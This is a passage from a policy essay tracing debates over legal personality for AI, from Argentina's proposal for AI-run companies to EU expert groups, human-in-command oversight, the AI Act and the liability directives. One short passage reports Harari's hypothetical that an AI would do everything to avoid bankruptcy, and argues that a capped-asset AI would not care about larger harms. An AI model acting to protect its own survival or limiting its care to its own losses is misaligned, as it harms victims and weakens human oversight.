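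Milei answered his critics in *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Presidencia de la Nación, 2026), an official statement of 18 June. He argued that if AI-run firms are riskier than others, the case for legal personality is stronger, because victims will need to identify the assets behind the activity. He would rather have "a net worth against which I can establish claim" than no protection at all.

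But without an AI company, victims would usually claim against the people or firms that deployed the AI, and they may have more money than the company would. If the company's capital is fixed, greater risk also widens the gap between that capital and the harm. Milei's argument works only with a rule that raises the capital as the risk grows, and he does not propose one in his statement.

Milei's reply to the historian Yuval Noah Harari is stronger. Harari had warned that an AI cannot go to prison but would do everything it could to avoid bankruptcy. Milei replied that such an AI might be very careful to obey the law. It might, but if it can lose only its €100,000, a €1,000,000 accident is no worse for it than a €100,000 one, so it has no extra reason to prevent the larger accident.

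The bill may leave more people liable than Milei's case for it suggests. According to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026), legal analyses of the draft found that even the most autonomous form needed a human representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reported in August that the original text had not required a responsible person. The two accounts may describe different duties, since someone liable for a company's obligations at formation is not necessarily liable for an accident three years later.

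In the Senate that month, Patricia Bullrich, the leader of the governing bloc, announced that automated companies would need someone responsible for them. She spoke of "physical" responsible parties and of human control. But as iProfesional describes the change, a natural or legal person could fill the role, and she said the board should include at least one suitably qualified legal person. If another company with limited liability can fill the role, victims might face two companies with almost no assets instead of one.

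The wording was still open when she spoke, and Pessarini reported on 27 September that the bill was still in committee. If Congress adopts a version with a solvent, fully liable backer, Argentina will have AI-run companies without the release from liability that the Committee feared. Their safety record will then be little evidence of how makers behave when only the machine has to pay.

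## What EU institutions did from 2018 to 2026

The European Commission published its AI strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, on 25 April 2018, almost 11 months after the Committee adopted its opinion. The strategy mentions the opinion once, noting that the Parliament had made wide-ranging recommendations on robotics and that the Committee "has also issued an opinion on the topic", with a footnote citing both. So the Commission knew about the opinion, but the citation doesn't show that the opinion influenced the strategy.

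The Commission took no position on legal personality. It acknowledged that advanced robots might act in ways nobody had envisaged when they entered service, and said it was assessing whether safety and liability law was adequate. It promised guidance on the product liability directive and a report on gaps in the law, both by mid-2019, and wanted an expert group to help with the analysis. The Committee had also asked for a review of existing law before any new legislation. But Moedas had already told the Parliament in February 2017 that the Commission needed in-depth analysis first, so it would probably have done this without the Committee's opinion.

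According to Solal, Muller said in June 2018 that the Commission had taken her suggestions "almost 100%" into account. Solal also described her 2017 text as a basis for the strategy. The strategy includes several things the opinion had asked for, such as a review of liability law, safety standards, training for workers, and a role for unions and civil society groups. But it does not use the phrase "human-in-command" or reject legal personality for robots.

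On the same occasion, Muller said she still wanted two ideas in legal texts. Humans should make any high-risk decision, perhaps with a machine's help. Where a machine did decide, a human should be able to explain its reasons, which she said required a human "in command". Her still having to ask for this suggests that "almost 100%" was too high.

The Committee's formal reply to the strategy was more modest. In *Artificial intelligence for Europe (communication)*, the Committee asked to take part in reviewing the laws on liability and product safety, and suggested a clear and mandatory EU framework for AI.

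### Other opponents of electronic personality

In March 2018, while the Commission was drafting the strategy, Nevejans wrote an open letter asking it not to create electronic persons. More than 150 experts had signed by the time Euronews (2018) covered the letter in April, and 257 had signed by 8 June, according to RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018). The signatories called the idea "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic".

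At the start of the text in UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?*, the signatories argued that it was wrong to assume nobody could prove who was liable for a self-learning robot. They blamed this assumption on an inflated view of what robots could do, a shallow understanding of how they learn, and science fiction.

They then rejected three models for a robot's legal status. Their objections to modelling it on a human being or a company were largely those in Nevejans's study, and they thought human rights for robots would conflict with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. They rejected the third model, a trust, in which a trustee manages property for someone else, because it would still need a human trustee and would not settle who was liable.

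The letter doesn't discuss the Committee's argument that makers would take less care. It also doesn't consider a status designed for robots rather than copied from an existing one, which is closer to what the Parliament had proposed.

At a seminar in Utrecht that May, the EU law scholar Sybe de Vries questioned whether the EU had the power to make robots legal persons, RENFORCE Blog reports. The EU can harmonise national laws when the single market requires it, but a new EU regime of civil law would be hard to achieve. The Commission therefore had a reason to avoid the subject, regardless of its view on moral hazard.

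The secretariat of COMECE, which represents the EU's Catholic bishops' conferences, objected on moral grounds, arguing that responsibility requires a capacity for freedom and that "freedom is more than autonomy". It also opposed treating robots under the rules on liability for animals, because that would move them towards the category of living things. COMECE was closer to the Committee in its practical conclusion that existing law, which made humans ultimately liable, already worked.

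### Muller's expert group

The clearest trace of the opinion is in the work of the High-Level Expert Group on AI. The Commission set up this 52-member panel, which included Muller, in June 2018 to write ethics guidelines and then policy recommendations. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group, writes in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that it published a draft in December 2018, received comments from more than 500 contributors and issued the final guidelines on 8 April 2019. Smuha adds that the group's first theoretical input was a statement by another advisory body, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies.

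The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* sets seven requirements, beginning with human agency and oversight. It lists three ways to achieve oversight: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command.

With a human in the loop, someone can intervene in every decision the system makes, though the group accepted that this was often neither possible nor desirable. With a human on the loop, someone can intervene during the system's design and monitor its operation. With a human in command, someone can oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decide whether, when and how to use it. In a bank that uses AI to assess loans, the human in the loop might be an employee who approves each loan, the human on the loop an employee who watches for odd patterns, and the human in command a manager who decides whether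 software should assess loans.

The definition of human-in-command closely resembles Muller's 2017 explanation that people should decide "if, when and how" to use AI. The shared phrase and idea, along with Muller's membership, make the definition the best evidence that the opinion had any influence, although it is unclear who drafted the passage.

The Committee had recommended human-in-command as the approach to AI in general, but the group's guidelines include it only as one of several ways to meet one of seven voluntary requirements.

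The High-Level Expert Group on AI published its second report, *Policy and investment recommendations for trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, on 26 June 2019. ALLAI, an organisation that Muller co-founded, picks out 15 of the report's more than 100 recommendations in its own *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*. One is to "refrain from establishing legal personality for AI systems or robots". Others are to map and evaluate existing EU law on AI, and to involve workers and address the loss of skills, which the Committee had also wanted in 2017.

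ALLAI says that its founders were proud to have contributed. COMECE's *Will the EU face AI’s ethical, legal and political challenges?* pointed out that COMECE had suggested rejecting legal personality in a submission of April 2017, the month before the Committee voted. Muller's claim is stronger than COMECE's because she was a member of the group, but some of the 51 other members may have opposed electronic persons long before they met her.

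### The liability experts

The Commission had also appointed an Expert Group on Liability for New Technologies, which concluded in its November 2019 report that, for the purposes of liability, it was "not necessary to give autonomous systems a legal personality".

The experts accepted that the law could create a person with obligations and no rights, but that person would need a fund to pay compensation, and the fund would in effect cap liability. Victims who wanted more would then try to sue the people behind the machine, which the experts called "piercing the electronic veil".

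They added that making a fully autonomous car a legal person would be a formality if the car could pay its victims as much as they would receive under existing law.

This argument about victims is better than the Committee's because it covers well-funded robots as well as poorly funded ones. It is less complete about makers, whose care would still depend on how insurers set the premium. The experts did address incentives elsewhere in the report, where they favoured strict liability for the person who controls a technology's risk and benefits from its operation, at least for machines that can cause significant harm in public places.

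The experts also showed how the law could fill a gap in liability without making robots legal persons. Suppose a surgical robot malfunctions and injures a patient in a way that nobody could have foreseen and that is unrelated to the robot's condition when it left the factory. If the hospital would have to pay for a comparable mistake by a human surgeon, the experts thought it would be inconsistent to deny the robot's patient compensation. The hospital could be held liable for the robot as it is for its staff.

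In the passage on personality, the experts cite the Parliament's resolution and the open letter, but not the Committee. Their only link to the opinion is therefore that they reached a similar, though narrower, conclusion. They saw "currently no need" for legal personality and took no position on whether, for example, an AI might one day sit on a company's board. A scholarly critique, *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, nonetheless objected to the "radical exclusion of electronic personhood".

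In January 2020, when the experts were about to present their findings to the Parliament, Agence Europe wrote in *Experts suggest that Commission should limit itself to 'adjustments'* that the Commission might well ignore the previous Parliament's call for legal personality for robots.

### The Parliament changes direction

Later in 2020 the Committee restated its position when the Commission asked for its view of a White Paper on AI. Muller was again rapporteur. The Committee adopted its reply, *White paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), on 15 July by 207 votes to none, with 6 abstentions. One of the reply's key points is that the EESC "continues to oppose the introduction of any form of legal personality for AI".

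On 20 October 2020, the European Parliament came to much the same view. In *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), it wrote that people who build, deploy or interfere with AI systems nearly always cause the harm those systems do, and that giving the systems legal personality was "not necessary". Where nobody could trace the harm to a particular human decision, the law could hold liable the people who create, maintain or control the risk. The vote was 626 to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to the Parliament's legislative summary, also titled *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020).

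The preamble to the draft law annexed to the resolution went further, saying that any changes to the law should start by clarifying that AI systems have "neither legal personality nor human conscience". It also said that whoever creates, maintains or controls an AI system should be accountable for the harm it causes, even if an operator blames the machine's autonomy for an accident. Members, who had asked the Commission in 2017 to consider making robots themselves pay for damage, now wanted EU law to rule that out.

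They also gave a reason that resembles the Committee's. The resolution begins by saying that liability both compensates victims and gives people an economic incentive to avoid causing harm. But this is a standard idea in the economics of law, so members did not need to get it from the Committee. The resolution cites both expert groups and Nevejans's study, but not the 2017 opinion. The draft law mentions a Committee opinion only in the standard wording for the one the Committee would have to give on the new bill.

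The draft kept much of the 2017 list. Operators of high-risk systems would be strictly liable and would have to buy insurance, though members now rejected a publicly funded EU compensation scheme. The draft also capped an operator's liability under the new rules at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage. The Committee's reasoning applies to this cap as it did to option 59(c), unless victims could also claim under another law.

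A second resolution, adopted the same day by 612 votes to 66 with 12 abstentions, rejected personality for a different reason. According to the European Parliament's summary, *Intellectual property rights for the development of artificial intelligence technologies* (2020), members feared that legal personality for AI could discourage human creators. This argument is also about incentives, but for creators rather than robot makers. *Refusing to award legal personality to AI* criticised the Parliament's change of mind, arguing that the Parliament "got it wrong".

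### Human oversight in the AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, made part of the human-in-command approach binding. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, guard against trusting it too readily, override its output, stop it, and decide not to use it in a particular situation.

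That last power is close to the expert group's definition of human-in-command, although Article 14 does not use the phrase. The Act's preamble refers to the group's guidelines and their seven requirements. This documents a link between the guidelines and the Act, and the opinion is plausibly linked to the guidelines through Muller.

Article 14 is still much narrower than what the Committee wanted. It lets a recruiter disregard the software's ranking of an applicant, but it gives neither the recruiter nor the applicants a say in whether the firm buys the software. Other parts of the Act go a little further. They ban a few uses outright, including some kinds of social scoring. Through these bans, society decides whether people may use AI for those purposes. The Act also requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Employers can still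 ignore any objections, so this requirement falls well short of letting workers keep control over their jobs.

The Act also departs from Muller's June 2018 proposal that humans should make high-risk decisions. It places more duties on the firms involved when the risk is high, but often still lets the machine decide as long as a human can oversee it.

### Two liability laws, one of which survived

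In September 2022 the Commission proposed two directives on liability, neither of which would have made an AI system a legal person. One of them, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped victims who had to prove fault. It would have let courts order firms to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a firm's fault had caused what the AI did.

The Committee adopted its opinion on this proposal on 25 January 2023, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. In the EESC's *Artificial intelligence liability directive*, it supported the plan but worried that judges and firms would interpret it differently, and asked for clear legal definitions. It also asked the Commission to closely monitor insurance and financial guarantees for AI liability, which it had ignored in 2017. Legal personality is not among the opinion's key points,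 and by then no one in the Commission was proposing it.

The Parliament suspended work on the proposal until the EU had adopted the AI Act. By February 2025 the Commission was planning to withdraw the proposal. Agence Europe's *In European Parliament, right and left at loggerheads* reported that Kosma Złotowski, the Polish conservative drafting the internal market committee's opinion, rejected the whole text and welcomed the planned withdrawal. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Committee on Internal Market and Consumer Protection adopted opinion* (2025) records that his committee recommended rejection on 20 May. The Commission then formally withdrew the proposal.

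Chambers and Partners' *The EU's approach to AI liability* describes the overall change as an inversion, from reforming liability to requiring firms to follow rules before harm occurs. The Committee had wanted both in 2017. But its argument against electronic persons depended on the fear of paying damages, and the withdrawn directive would have helped victims who must prove a firm's fault.

The other proposal became law as the new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that firms place on the market after 9 December 2026. It keeps liability without proof of fault and makes clear that software is a product. Someone who supplies a defective AI model as a component of a robot can be liable alongside the robot's manufacturer, which partly addresses Zucca's concern about developers. Courts must consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after sale when they judge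 whether it is defective.

The directive also bars any limit, by contract or national law, on what a producer owes a victim. The 1985 version let member states cap a producer's total liability for identical products with the same defect, at no less than €70 million. Removing the cap strengthens the pressure on producers that the Committee wanted to preserve, although a producer with few assets can still fail to pay. The EESC's *Revision of the product liability directive* supported the no-fault regime and asked lawmakers to keep its balance between manufacturers and victims. However, it was backing a Commission proposal, and its support is not evidence that the 2017 opinion influenced the new law.

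### The Committee since then

The Committee restated its position on legal personality in 2020, and there is no sign that it has changed its mind since. Its more recent work is mostly about how to use AI. The EESC's *Apply AI Strategy* (2026) welcomes the Commission's plan to speed up the responsible use of AI and praises the plan's alignment with the AI Act's human-centric approach. The Committee adopted the text on 21 January by 212 votes to none, with 8 abstentions.

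Members still use the phrase "human-in-command", but they disagree about what it requires. When the Committee debated AI at work, its Employers' Group proposed a counter-opinion, which lost by 112 votes to 136, with 11 abstentions. The group's president, Stefano Mallia, argued in the Bulgarian Industrial Association's *EESC Employers' Group lodges counter-opinion* that the EU should fully enforce the laws it already has, "ensuring that the 'human in command' principle is followed". A Workers' Group rapporteur had brought the phrase into the Committee's work to give workers more control over AI, and employers were now using it to argue that existing law was enough.
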